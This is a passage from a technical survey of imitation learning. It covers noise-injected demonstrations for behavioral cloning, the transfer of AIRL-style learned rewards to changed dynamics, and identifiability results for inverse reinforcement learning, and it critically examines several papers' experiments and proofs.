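| Half normal, half noisy | Robot with expert | At most constant · (T/σ²) · J_demo |

On HalfCheetah and Humanoid, adding noise to the demonstrator's actions improved behavioral cloning to about the level of DAgger and DART, even though Zhang and colleagues collected all the data before training any clone. More noise (larger σ) worked better, within limits. Storing the noisy actions instead of the intended ones ruined the HalfCheetah clone at σ = 1.

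Laskey and colleagues found that equal noise in every direction produced unsafe policies. This is probably compatible with Zhang and colleagues' result, because the two groups used very different amounts of noise. Laskey and colleagues gave each motor noise with a standard deviation of 1, so on Humanoid's 17 motors the noise vector typically had a length of about 4. Zhang and colleagues kept that length at 0.25 or less on the same robot. In an additional experiment, Laskey and colleagues found that noise in random directions could match DART if its total size was right. The benefit of DART's fitting step may therefore come more from the size of the noise than from its direction.

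### Pushes, actuator noise and new starting states

Recording demonstrations with noisy actions directly prepares a clone for actuator noise. On the cart, a clone that has learned u = −0.5x holds the cart near the mark, with a standard deviation in position about 1.15 times that of the noise. A clone with u = −0.5|x| eventually crosses the mark and then moves away. Training on noisy demonstrations also prepares the clone for an occasional push, provided the push leaves the cart in a region the demonstrations covered. A steady wind shifts even the expert's resting place away from the mark, and the noise-trained clone copies that limitation.

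Noise also helps a clone handle small changes in the starting state. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the disturbed expert almost never goes beyond x = −0.35, so a cart that starts at x = −1 is still outside the data, although a smooth rule may extrapolate correctly. Noise of this size would help little with the rearranged scenes in MAGICAL, where the robot needs a different route.

*Safe Learning of Locomotion Skills from MPC* (2024) measured the largest push from which each cloned walking policy recovered at least 80% of the time. Plain BC withstood smaller pushes than two DAgger-style methods. Of those two, the one that collected data in dangerous states did slightly better for most push directions. Training data evidently matter for push recovery, but the better policies got theirs from extra expert labels, not from injected noise.

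Random noise may also miss the errors that matter most. *SAFE-GIL* (2024) instead disturbs the expert toward danger during recording, so the data include recoveries from near-accidents. *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) extends this to more complex robots. At each step, its algorithm simulates many action sequences, finds those that keep the robot farthest from obstacles, and disturbs the expert in the opposite direction.

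In tests of a four-legged robot among obstacles in a new layout, with random starting positions, BC with random noise was no safer or more successful than plain BC. DART helped somewhat, and the worst-case disturbances helped most. Hitting an obstacle usually takes several errors in the same direction, and random errors tend to cancel. On a simulated racing car, where a single small error matters more, random noise did help. On an unseen track, plain BC drove 26 m on average, BC with uniform noise 43 m, BC with Gaussian noise 49 m, and the worst-case method 68 m.

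Qiu and colleagues also compared their method with GAIL on the four-legged robot. With fewer than 60 demonstrations, the two had similar collision rates, but GAIL reached the goal much less often because it circled obstacles or missed the goal. With more demonstrations, GAIL took more direct routes but collided more often. This is the closest published comparison of disturbance-trained BC with GAIL, but nothing pushed the robot or corrupted its commands during the test. The two-armed assembly test in the previous section added noise to actions, but its BC policies learned from undisturbed demonstrations. Whether noise-trained BC withstands pushes better or worse than GAIL therefore remains untested.

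### Safety and effort

Noise makes demonstrations harder and riskier to record. It has to enter the control system while the expert is acting, so it cannot improve existing recordings. For the four-legged robot, raising the maximum disturbance from 30% to 70% of the control range cut the collision rate from 37% to 19%, but Qiu and colleagues warn that larger disturbances can push the robot into states from which no expert could recover. They computed the disturbances and recorded the demonstrations in simulation, where a crash does no damage. Steering a real robot or a human driver's car toward obstacles would be much harder to justify.

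The expert also has to respond well after a disturbance. On the racing car, DAgger did worse than plain BC because the scripted expert responded too aggressively when the car was far from the expert's usual line. Tahara, Sasaki and colleagues (2022), in *Disturbance-injected Robust Imitation Learning with Task Achievement*, found that disturbance methods learn poor policies when the quality of the demonstrations varies. Their method gives more weight to demonstrations that achieved more of the task, and they tested it on excavation with a real robot. People may also correct the same error in different ways. *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (2021) fits a policy that can represent several good actions in one state, and chooses the noise level at the same time.

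Action chunking and noise injection also interfere with each other. A clone that predicts a long chunk of actions from one state has to fit the expert's reactions to disturbances that have not happened yet, and these reactions act like random errors in the training data.

### When the expert's correction is wrong

Noisy demonstrations teach a clone what the expert would do, which is useful only if the expert would be right. A clone trained at b = 1 with plenty of noise learns the expert's rule very accurately, but at b = 5 that rule makes the cart diverge. More noise cannot help, because the expert never demonstrates the gentler push that the stronger motor needs.

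For smaller changes in physics, noise can still help, because the expert's correction is roughly right and the clone only has to reproduce it. Qiu and colleagues trained clones in simulation to fly a small quadrotor past obstacles, then flew them on a real one, where the dynamics, sensors and motors all differed slightly. The disturbance-trained clone completed 9 of 12 real flights and the plain BC clone completed 3 of 12, though these are small samples. In simulation, their success rates were 73% and 41%. In one failure, the plain clone backed away from an obstacle and kept going backward even when an opening appeared, because its demonstrations contained very little backward flight.

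Chunking can make a change in physics more harmful. The cart's expert tolerates any motor strength b between 0 and 4 because it measures the position before every push. Suppose a clone plans ten pushes at once, each sized to halve the remaining distance under the original motor strength. The pushes add up to about −x, so the cart ends near (1 − b)x, and repeated chunks bring it to the target only if b is below about 2. At b = 3, the expert halves the distance with every push, while the chunked clone doubles it with every chunk.

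## Retraining on a learned reward: the moved wall and the disabled ant

If a learner had inferred what the cart's expert was trying to achieve, it could practise with a stronger motor and find the gentler push that motor needs. This is the usual argument for inferring a reward instead of copying a policy. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites Ng and Russell (2000) for the idea that a reward describes a task more abstractly and compactly than a policy does, so it should carry over better to situations the demonstrations did not cover.

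Retraining can fail, though, either because the learned reward favors the wrong behavior in the new environment or because the reward is right but training doesn't find the behavior it favors. Both failures lead to a low final score, so the score alone doesn't show which one happened.

### How AIRL separates a reward from its environment

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced AIRL to recover rewards that survive a change of dynamics. AIRL keeps GAIL's training loop but gives the discriminator a fixed form,

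D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s)),

where f is a trainable function and π(a|s) is the current policy's probability for the action, which the algorithm simply fills in. A high D means "expert". The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s,a) − log π(a|s). The second term is a bonus for randomness, so f plays the part of the reward.

This f transfers poorly to environments with different dynamics. Once the learner matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs ½ everywhere, which requires exp f(s,a) to equal the expert's action probability. So f = log π_E(a|s), where π_E is the expert's policy. In maximum-entropy theory this is the advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state, counting everything that follows. Those later outcomes depend on the dynamics, so the old dynamics are built into f.

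Suppose the cart's expert pushes −0.5x plus a small random amount with variance σ². Then, up to a constant, f = −(u + 0.5x)²/(2σ²). This is the copying reward from the first section, and retraining on it at b = 5 makes the cart diverge. In any environment, if the reward is log π_E plus the randomness bonus, every state has the same value, so where an action leads doesn't matter and the best policy is the expert's old one. Retraining on an unrestricted f can therefore at best recreate the frozen policy, despite considerable extra computation.

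Fu and colleagues' solution was to split f into two parts:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where s′ is the next state, g is the reward to keep, and h is a shaping term. Added up over a whole run, the h terms cancel except for the one at the starting state, so they cannot change which policy is best. This is potential shaping. In the ideal case h learns the value of each state, meaning the reward to expect from there onward, and g is left with the true reward.

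The split works only if g cannot depend on the action. Suppose the cart's true reward is −x², and a position x has value V(x). At b = 1 the advantage is −x² + γV(x + u) − V(x). If g can depend on the push u, it can equal this whole expression, which assumes that the cart lands at x + u. At b = 5 the cart lands at x + 5u, but g still scores the push as if it led to x + u. If g depends only on x, the effect of the push has to enter through h(x′), where x′ is the position the cart actually reached. Fu and colleagues proved that g then equals the true reward up to a constant, under certain conditions on the environment. One condition is that the true reward depends only on the state, so the proof doesn't cover an expert whose reward also penalizes effort, such as −(x² + 2u²).

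Fu and colleagues also trained D on the learner's samples from the previous 20 rounds, so that it would retain what it had learned about earlier policies' behavior. After training, they kept g and used it to train a new policy from scratch in the changed environment.

### Random problems, a maze and an ant

The first test used small random problems with 16 states and four actions, where the only reward was 1 for any action in one particular state. State-only AIRL recovered this reward, and when Fu and colleagues drew new transition probabilities, the policy trained on it was optimal. When the reward could also depend on the action, AIRL instead recovered an advantage function, and the policy trained on that was barely better than acting at random. In problems this small, the best policy for a given reward can be computed almost exactly, so the failure came from the learned reward, not the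 retraining.

In the second test, a point had to reach a goal in a maze. The way round the wall was on the left during the demonstrations, but Fu and colleagues then moved the wall so that the way round was on the right. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. A frozen GAIL policy scored −29.9 because it kept heading for the old gap. They also tried retraining in the new maze on rewards from GAN-GCL, a related method whose discriminator classifies whole runs instead of single steps. This scored −40.2 with a state-action reward and −41.8 with a state-only one, both worse than the frozen policy.

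In the third test, Fu and colleagues changed the agent's body. The expert was a four-legged ant that ran forward, and the test ant had its two front legs shrunk and disabled. With AIRL's reward, it learned to turn around to face forward and crawl on its hind legs, a gait absent from the demonstrations. The table gives average returns over five runs.

| What the learner carried over | Practice on the disabled ant | Return |
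|---|---|---|
| GAIL policy, frozen | No | −58.8 |
| GAN-GCL reward, state-action | Yes | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL reward, state-only | Yes | −43.4 |
| AIRL reward, state-only | Yes | 130.3 |
| True reward | Yes | 315.5 |

The gap between 130.3 and −58.8 is the best-known result in this literature, but it is not a fair comparison of AIRL with GAIL, because Fu and colleagues trained only AIRL's policy on the disabled ant. The obvious way to make the comparison fairer would have been to train GAIL there too, using the old demonstrations, but they did not do this.

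AIRL's state-action version is a better comparison. It had the same demonstrations and the same practice on the disabled ant, but it failed to move forward at all. So practice alone was not enough, and limiting the reward term g to states explains the difference. GAN-GCL is a less useful control because it did badly on most ordinary tasks, even with no change to the environment or the ant.

Retraining on AIRL's reward still scored only 41% of what retraining on the true reward did. The same optimizer reached 315.5 with the true reward, so the shortfall comes from the learned reward, which was either somewhat wrong or harder to optimize. In the robot experiments, g was a weighted sum of its inputs. That is probably adequate when running faster is always better, but it could not represent a preference for a particular speed.

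Limiting g to states also has a price when nothing changes. Fu and colleagues measured this on four standard tasks with 50 demonstrations each:

| | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1,358.7 | 140.2 | 1,642.8 |
| AIRL, state-action | −204.7 | 1,238.6 | 139.1 | 1,839.8 |
| AIRL, state-only | −221.5 | 1,089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
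| Expert | −179.6 | 1,537.9 | 141.1 | 1,811.2 |

On HalfCheetah, the state-only version of AIRL earned 891.9, less than half the state-action version's 1,839.8. The state-action version matches GAIL on ordinary tasks, but the state-only version is the one that transfers, so anyone using AIRL has to choose between them before knowing whether the dynamics will change.

### Other groups' ants

*f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) repeated the ant test with a method that, from the start, learns a reward that depends only on states. The method repeatedly trains a policy on the current reward, uses a classifier to estimate how much more often the expert visits each state than the learner, and raises the reward along runs through states the learner visits too rarely. On the disabled ant, a policy retrained on this reward scored 141.1, and one retrained on a state-only reward from an older maximum-entropy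 method scored 145.5.

Their figures for AIRL and the true reward match those of Fu and colleagues and were presumably taken from that paper. Their figure for the frozen GAIL policy, −29.9, is the earlier paper's score for the maze, not the ant, which looks like a copying error. Because the baselines were probably borrowed, small differences between the three learned rewards mean little. Policies trained on any of the three got less than half the return of those trained on the true reward. AIRL's discriminator does not seem to be essential.

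Ni and colleagues also trained new policies from scratch on the learned rewards in the original environment, a test that should come before any transfer. With one demonstration, policies trained on f-IRL's rewards earned between 82% and 102% of the expert's return on four robots. In their version of AIRL, which used a different optimizer from the original, AIRL's own policy reached at most 1% of the expert's return on three of the robots and 19% on HalfCheetah. A new policy trained on the HalfCheetah reward had a slightly negative return. Since the dynamics were unchanged, this was a failure to learn the reward.

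*oIRL* (2020) reports results for frozen AIRL policies on two other altered ants. With one leg shortened, the AIRL policy scored 134.3, compared with 335.4 for a policy trained on that ant with the true reward. With all the legs doubled in length, it scored −11.6, compared with 142.9. A frozen policy can evidently keep a fair share of its return when the damage is mild, so the −58.8 on the ant with two disabled legs should not be taken as typical of frozen policies. The 134.3 also doesn't show that AIRL's reward transfers, because no policy was retrained on that reward.

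### The dispute over the optimizer

Several later papers found that AIRL's rewards transferred badly. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites Arnob (2020), Xu, Gao and Hsu (2022) and Hoshino and colleagues (2022), and argues that they used the wrong reinforcement learning algorithm either to learn the reward or to retrain on it.

The PPO algorithm updates the policy from fresh experience only, while SAC reuses old experience, adds a bonus for randomness, and usually needs much less practice. Zhang and colleagues learned AIRL rewards with each algorithm, then retrained on every reward with both. They used five transfers, with five runs each: three between mazes with different walls, one from the normal ant to the disabled ant, and one to an ant with legs twice as long.

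| | Retrained with PPO | Retrained with SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learned with PPO | Did well in the first maze, fell behind elsewhere | Close to the true reward in all five |
| Reward learned with SAC | Poor | Poor |

This design shows whether a failure came from the reward or from the retraining. A reward learned with SAC did badly whichever algorithm did the retraining, so the problem was the reward. On the harder transfers, a reward learned with PPO produced a good policy when SAC did the retraining but not when PPO did, so the problem there was the retraining. The success of learning the reward with PPO and retraining with SAC didn't depend on a lucky stopping point, because rewards saved at five other points late in training worked about as well.

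What makes this awkward in practice is that SAC was the better choice for ordinary imitation. On four robots AIRL with SAC learned faster than AIRL with PPO and came close to the expert. A developer who picked the reward whose policy imitated best would have picked the one that didn't transfer. (Ni and colleagues' AIRL also used SAC and barely learned at all. Zhang and colleagues updated the policy several times for each discriminator update, and they had far more demonstration data.)

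Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to SAC's randomness bonus. They show that if the expert maximizes reward alone and the learner maximizes reward plus the bonus, the recovered reward contains an extra term, the average log-probability of the expert's next action. That term reflects how the expert behaved under the old dynamics, so it misleads a learner under new ones.

The explanation is probably incomplete. AIRL's training signal, f − log π, already contains a randomness bonus, so the PPO learner also maximizes one. SAC adds a second bonus, which keeps pushing the policy toward randomness even after it matches the expert. But Fu and colleagues also added a randomness bonus to their optimizer, with a weight of 1 in the maze, and their maze reward transferred. SAC differs from PPO in other ways, including its reuse of old experience, so an experiment that switched off only SAC's added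 bonus would help test the explanation.

The frozen policy in this study, trained with BC, did worse than the best AIRL combination in all five transfers, but like the frozen GAIL policy, it was not trained in the new environment. The algorithm as written also transfers the whole training signal, log D − log(1 − D), rather than g alone, so it does not quite replicate the 2017 method.

### Rewards that forget what bad behavior looks like

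A learned reward can also fail if the discriminator forgets what it learned early in training. The discriminator first learns to distinguish the expert from a policy that flails, and later from a near-perfect copy. By then it may no longer recognize flailing. A new policy trained from scratch starts out flailing, so the reward may guide it poorly at the start, when it has the most to learn.

In *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) demonstrated this on HalfCheetah without changing the physics. They saved GAIL's discriminator every five rounds and used each copy to score recordings from a separate policy as it improved from useless to good. Early copies were better at telling the useless recordings from the expert's. The final copy scored the useless recordings higher than the good ones.

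Their method, DARL, averages the rewards from all the saved discriminators. It also tries to remove the old dynamics from the reward by passing the state and the action through separate encoders, trained so that their output helps as little as possible in predicting the next state. AIRL's approach is to keep the action out of g, but DARL's reward may still depend on the action, for instance to penalize effort.

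Luo and colleagues tested the rewards under gravity ranging from about 54% to 183% of normal. After each update of the new policy, they checked if the learned reward and the true reward agreed on whether the policy had improved or worsened. Guessing would produce agreement about half the time. Across the four robots, the two rewards agreed on 91% to 94% of updates for DARL, 29% to 61% for state-only AIRL, and 24% to 53% for state-action AIRL. Each reward was judged on the policies it trained, so the methods did not all face the same test, but DARL also did better on returns. Its returns were close to those from the true reward and at least as high as a frozen GAIL policy's, while the other learned rewards failed to train a working policy.

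The AIRL scores may understate what AIRL can do, because Luo and colleagues took every competing method's reward from its final discriminator. Another experiment suggests that forgetting and dependence on dynamics are separate problems. With averaging but no pressure on the encoders, the HalfCheetah reward could train a policy under normal gravity but not a useful one under changed gravity. DARL was sensitive to the amount of pressure, because too much removed information that the reward needed.

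### Retraining for new starts and goals

Szot and colleagues transferred learned rewards to new starting positions and goals without changing the physics. Their experiments are useful here because, unlike the ant experiments, they include scores for both the retrained and the frozen policy from the same AIRL run.

They argue that AIRL and its relatives reward the neighborhood of the demonstrations and give little guidance anywhere else. Their own method, BC-IRL, judges a reward by the policy it produces:

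1. Run the policy and update it by one step of PPO on the current reward.
2. Measure the squared difference between the updated policy's actions and the expert's, on the demonstrations.
3. Work out how a small change in the reward would have changed that PPO step, and adjust the reward so that the difference shrinks.

In a simple test, a point had to reach the center of a plane, and the four demonstrations together formed an X. AIRL's reward was high along the X and low everywhere else, while BC-IRL's rose smoothly toward the center from all sides. Szot and colleagues trained new policies on these rewards from starting positions off the X. After 5 million steps, the average squared distance from the goal was 0.04 with BC-IRL's reward, 0.53 with AIRL's and 1.04 with f-IRL's. After 15 million steps, AIRL's was down to 0.08. AIRL's reward peaked in nearly the right place, but the new policy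 took longer to find the peak. The failure was therefore in retraining, and a better-shaped reward avoids it.

A harder test used a simulated seven-joint robot arm that had to reach a point in space. The demonstrations had goals in a cube 0.2 m wide, and the test goals came from larger cubes. The table gives success rates in percent. For the lower three rows, the experimenters left out every start and goal from the original region.

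| Test goals | BC-IRL, retrained | AIRL, retrained | BC-IRL, frozen | AIRL, frozen | BC, frozen | GAIL, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 100 | 96 | 94 | 89 | 86 | 88 |
| 0.4 m | 100 | 94 | 70 | 57 | 56 | 58 |
| 0.55 m | 76 | 34 | 48 | 38 | 35 | 37 |
| 0.25 m, new only | 100 | 98 | 87 | 74 | 73 | 76 |
| 0.4 m, new only | 100 | 88 | 70 | 58 | 52 | 54 |
| 0.55 m, new only | 78 | 34 | 49 | 42 | 39 | 42 |

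For goals up to 0.4 m, retraining on AIRL's reward raised success from 57% to 94%. This supports the claim that a reward transfers better than a policy, though only the retrained policy had extra training. In the largest cube, retraining on AIRL's reward gave 34% success, slightly less than AIRL's policy achieved without retraining and no better than BC. Retraining on BC-IRL's reward with the same algorithm gave 76%, so AIRL's reward accounts for most of that failure. The frozen AIRL, BC and GAIL policies were within a few points of each other in every row.

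### New pairs of dynamics and goals

*ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) changes the dynamics and the goal together. The learner has demonstrations for several pairings of dynamics and goal. The test pairs a dynamics setting and a goal that each appeared in the demonstrations, but never together. ConTraIRL trains one encoder for the dynamics and one for the goal. It rewards a state for being similar to expert states under the same dynamics, as measured by the dynamics encoder, and to expert states with the same goal, as measured by the goal encoder. Both comparisons use expert states from the same phase of the task, such as standing, walking or running.

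On four simulated robots, this gave 93% to 97% of the expert's return on unseen pairs. TraIRL, an earlier method with a single shared representation, gave 50% to 57%. When the goal stayed fixed and only the dynamics varied, both methods reached at least 96%, so the separate encoders matter mainly when the goal and the dynamics both change. In simulated tasks where robots feed people, give them a drink or scratch an itch, ConTraIRL succeeded 62% of the time with obstacles in new places, compared with 31% for the next-best method.

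These scores depend on access that AIRL never had. ConTraIRL learns its reward while practising in the target environment, which supplies labels for the dynamics, the goal and the phase. It also gets 20% of the states from one expert run under the target conditions. Gui and colleagues varied this percentage on HalfCheetah. ConTraIRL's return was 95% of the expert's with 20% of the states, 53% with 10%, and 27% with 5%. With no expert states from the target conditions, it was 4%, and none of the three competing methods exceeded 6%. The learners could still practise on the target robot, but they lacked a usable reward.

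## When a reward can be carried to new dynamics: a two-state counterexample

When retraining on a learned reward fails, a better training algorithm sometimes helps. In other cases, no algorithm can help because the demonstrations contain too little information to identify a reward that works under new dynamics. Several groups have tried to prove which demonstrations contain enough. Most of their theorems assume finitely many states and an expert that maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness. Such an expert takes every action with some probability and better actions more often, so its action probabilities show how much better one action is than another. An expert that always took the best action would show only which action is best.

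### How a shaped reward misleads

Potential shaping, which AIRL uses to split its reward in two, assigns any number h(s) to each state and changes the reward to

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[h(s′) | s,a] − h(s),

where s′ is the next state and E averages over the places action a may lead. Because this doesn't change which policy is best, demonstrations from one environment cannot separate r from r′. For an expert with a randomness bonus, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that this is the only ambiguity: any two rewards that explain its full policy differ by potential shaping.

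Suppose an agent in one of two rooms, numbered 0 and 1, can press button A to stay where it is or button B to move to the other room. It receives a reward of 1 for each step that starts in room 1 and nothing for each step that starts in room 0. Let γ = 0.9, with h = 0 for room 0 and h = 10 for room 1.

| Room and button | Effect | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room 0, A | Stay | 0 | 0 |
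| Room 0, B | Go to room 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Room 1, A | Stay | 1 | 0 |
| Room 1, B | Go to room 0 | 1 | −9 |

Under either reward, the best policy is to go to room 1 and stay there. After the two buttons are swapped, pressing B in room 0 still earns a shaped reward of 9 but keeps the agent in room 0. An agent retrained on the shaped reward therefore goes to room 0 and presses B forever, earning a shaped reward of 9 per step and no true reward.

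Like AIRL's state-action reward, the shaped reward depends on where each action led under the old dynamics. Shaping also relates the two cart rewards in the first section. With h(x) = −2x² and no discounting, it turns −(x² + 2u²) into −4(u + 0.5x)², which is four times the reward that penalizes only deviation from the expert's rule.

### AIRL's theorem

Fu and colleagues call a reward disentangled for a set of dynamics if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under all of them. They proved that AIRL's state-only reward is disentangled for all dynamics if the true reward is also state-only and the training dynamics are "decomposable". Dynamics are decomposable if every pair of states is linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if both are linked to a third state.

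The proof starts from two state-only rewards, the true r and the recovered g, that explain the same expert. They differ by shaping, so some function f satisfies

g(s) − r(s) = γ · E[f(s′) | s,a] − f(s) for every state s and action a.

The left side does not depend on the action, so E[f(s′) | s,a] must be the same for every action in s. If each action leads to a single state, f is equal at all the states that s can reach in one step. Because the states are linked, f is then equal at every state, so g equals r plus a constant. Adding a constant to the reward never changes the best policy.

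When actions have random effects, the expert's behavior may not identify the reward even if the states are linked. Suppose the agent lands in room 0 with probability 75%, and in room 1 otherwise, whichever button it presses. The rooms are linked because both can be reached from either one. But the expert presses buttons at random because its choice makes no difference, so a reward of 1 for room 1 fits its behavior as well as a reward of −1 for room 1.

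### The rank condition of 2024

Zhang and colleagues, whose experiments with PPO and SAC appear in the previous section, proposed replacing decomposability with a condition on a matrix. Let P hold the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the expert's policy, averaged over its actions, and let |S| be the number of states. Their condition is rank(P − I) = |S| − 1, where the rank is the number of independent rows and I is the identity matrix. To show that decomposability is too weak, they give this example with three states:

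| From | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| State 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| State 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

State 2 leads to all three states, so they are all linked, but P − I has rank 1 instead of 2. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AIRL cannot extract a disentangled reward here.

They average the shaping equation over the expert's actions, which gives b = (γP − I)f, where b = g − r. They then suppose that γP − I has rank |S| − 1, let γ approach 1, and conclude that f and b must be constant.

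This does not work because γP − I is invertible, with rank |S|, for any discount γ below 1. In the three-state example at γ = 0.9, its determinant is −0.007. The averaged equation therefore has a solution f for every b, so it rules out no value of b. Letting γ approach 1 does not fix the proof, because f has to be constant only if b is already zero, and the proof is supposed to determine b.

The dead buttons are a counterexample. Both rows of P are (0.75, 0.25), so P − I has rank 1, as the condition requires. But a reward and its opposite both explain the expert.

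Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat the argument. They assume that each state has a single best action, which isn't true with the dead buttons, but they write that ties make no difference to the analysis. They also draw each row of P at random from all possible distributions and show that, when there are many states, P − I almost certainly has the required rank. They infer that AIRL's poor transfer comes from the reinforcement learning algorithm rather than AIRL itself. Their experiments may still show that the algorithm is at fault, but the rank condition is insufficient, so showing that it usually holds doesn't support the inference.

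The three-state matrix P does not determine whether the reward is recoverable either. Suppose state 2 has three actions, each of which always leads to a different state, and the expert uses them equally often. The shaping equation then holds for each action separately and makes f equal at all three states, so AIRL could recover a state-only reward. If every action in state 2 instead leads to a uniformly random state, f can be anything. Both cases have the same P because P averages over the expert's actions.

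A correct test uses a separate transition matrix Pₐ for each action a. It subtracts each of the other actions' matrices from that of one chosen action and stacks the differences. One expert determines a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when this stack has rank |S| − 1. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) credits the condition to Cao and colleagues. With two states, the required rank is 1. The working buttons pass, but the dead buttons fail because their matrices are identical and the difference has rank 0.

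### Two experts with the same reward

If the true reward may depend on the action, for instance because the expert dislikes effort, a single expert is never enough. Cao and colleagues proved that for any choice of values v(s), exactly one reward makes a given policy π optimal with those values:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · E[v(s′) | s,a],

where λ is the weight of the randomness bonus. Someone who knows the whole policy still has one free number for each state.

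A second expert with the same reward but different dynamics provides a second formula for the same r. Setting the two formulas equal gives one equation for each state and action, with 2|S| unknown values. Rolland and colleagues turned this into a test that is easy to compute. For each action, place I − γPₐ from the first environment beside I − γ′P′ₐ from the second, then stack these blocks for all the actions. The two experts determine the reward up to a constant if and only if

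rank of the stack = 2|S| − 1.

The rank cannot reach 2|S|, because adding a constant to the reward does not change the expert's behavior. The two-room building before and after the electrician's visit gives a 4 × 4 matrix of rank 3, the highest possible, so it passes. Someone who watched an expert in both versions would see the expert switch from B to A in room 0 and would reject the shaped reward. The experts can also share an environment if they discount the future differently and the environment passes the test on differences between actions.

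Some rewards cannot be identified however many experts there are. For example, a driver's behavior does not reveal that they enjoy sunny days, because they cannot change the weather. Rolland and colleagues proved that a reward is never fully identifiable when part of the state evolves regardless of the agent's actions. In their model of a firm's investment decisions, which includes random productivity shocks, the matrix has rank 552, and identification would require rank 799.

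A reward can transfer without being fully identified. Rolland and colleagues proved that every reward compatible with the first two experts gives an optimal policy in a third environment exactly when observing a third expert there would not narrow down the reward further. The investment model meets this condition for a third environment with much larger shocks. In a grid world, four experts under different wind patterns were enough for transfer to other patterns, although they did not determine the reward.

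### An exactly reversed reward

These results assume that the observer knows the experts' exact action probabilities, but recordings provide only estimates. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) constructs an example in which the estimation error is disastrous.

It has two states and two actions, which can again be rooms and buttons. The true reward is 1 in room 1 and 0 in room 0, the discount is 0.9, the agent starts in either room with equal probability, and λ = 1. Two experts demonstrate:

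- The first has dead buttons and lands in room 0 with probability 0.75.
- The second lands in room 0 with probability 0.25, or 0.25 + β after pressing A in room 0.

Suppose an algorithm recovers −1 for room 1 and 0 for room 0, the exact negative of the true reward. The first expert is optimal under this reversed reward, and the second presses B slightly too often. In room 0, the second expert presses B with probability about 0.5 + 0.225β, while an agent penalized for being in room 1 would press it with probability about 0.5 − 0.225β. At β = 0.01, these probabilities are 50.2% and 49.8%, and the second expert scores about 0.0001 below the best possible under the reversed reward. An observer would need around 200,000 recorded choices in room 0 before the expert's preference for B was two standard errors from an even split.

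The rank test for two experts passes for every β above zero, because it checks only whether the environments differ in the right way, not by how much. AIRL's restriction to state-only rewards doesn't help either, since the reversed reward is state-only.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour then use the reversed reward in a new environment and report a loss of about 4.81. Their description of that environment appears to contain an error. As printed, taking A in room 1 leads to room 0 and everything else leads to room 1, which gives a loss of about 1.14. The loss is about 4.81 if taking A in room 0 keeps the agent there and everything else leads to room 1. They also report a distance of 1.51 between the two rewards, which fits this second version.

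The loss in the second version is easy to check if we ignore the randomness bonus. An agent that starts in room 1 can never leave, so it loses nothing. From room 0, an agent with the true reward presses B and earns 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. With the reversed reward, it presses A forever and earns 0. Half of all runs start in room 0, so the average loss is 4.5 out of a possible 9.5. Including the bonus raises the loss to 4.81, which is a total over the run and equals 0.48 on the per-step scale of the paper's theorems.

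### Principal angles

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank test with a measure of how different two environments are. The shaping terms that one environment allows form a subspace, like a line or a plane, in the space of all rewards. One expert determines the reward up to a term in that subspace, and two experts, one in each environment, determine it up to a term that lies in both subspaces. If the subspaces are nearly parallel, small errors in the estimated policies can cause a large error in the reward, just as the crossing point of two nearly parallel lines moves a long way when one line shifts slightly.

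Principal angles extend the angle between two lines to larger subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that pair, and so on. For two environments the first angle is always zero, because both allow constant shifts of the reward. The second angle, θ₂, therefore determines how well two experts identify the reward. It is above zero exactly when the rank test passes.

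Their main guarantee concerns a recovered reward under which both experts are within ε̂ of optimal. A policy trained on it, in any dynamics with the same states and actions, loses at most

ε̂ / (η · σ · sin²(θ₂/2)),

where η and σ depend on the problem. For the two-room environments, the angle has this effect:

| Pair of environments | θ₂ | 1/sin²(θ₂/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons before and after rewiring | 84° | 2.2 |
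| Reversed-reward example, β = 0.75 | 36° | 11 |
| Reversed-reward example, β = 0.1 | 3.8° | 900 |
| Reversed-reward example, β = 0.01 | 0.37° | 98,000 |

The bound is too loose for forecasting. One factor in 1/σ is exp(2R/(λ(1 − γ))), where R is the largest possible reward. With R = 1, λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, this factor is about 5 × 10⁸. It grows as λ shrinks and the expert becomes less random. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and present the result as a sufficient condition for the worst case.

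The other guarantee needs only one expert but covers only similar dynamics. If the expert is within ε̂ of optimal under the recovered reward, the loss in a new environment is at most

(2/η) · max(2ε̂/σ, D² · sin² θ_max),

where θ_max is the largest principal angle between the old and new environments and D is the greatest distance between any two rewards under consideration. Even with perfect demonstrations, the second term remains. Similar transition probabilities guarantee a small angle, but a small angle does not require similar probabilities. Dead buttons that lead to room 0 with probability 75% and dead buttons that do so with probability 25% have an angle of zero, because the agent's choices don't matter in either case.

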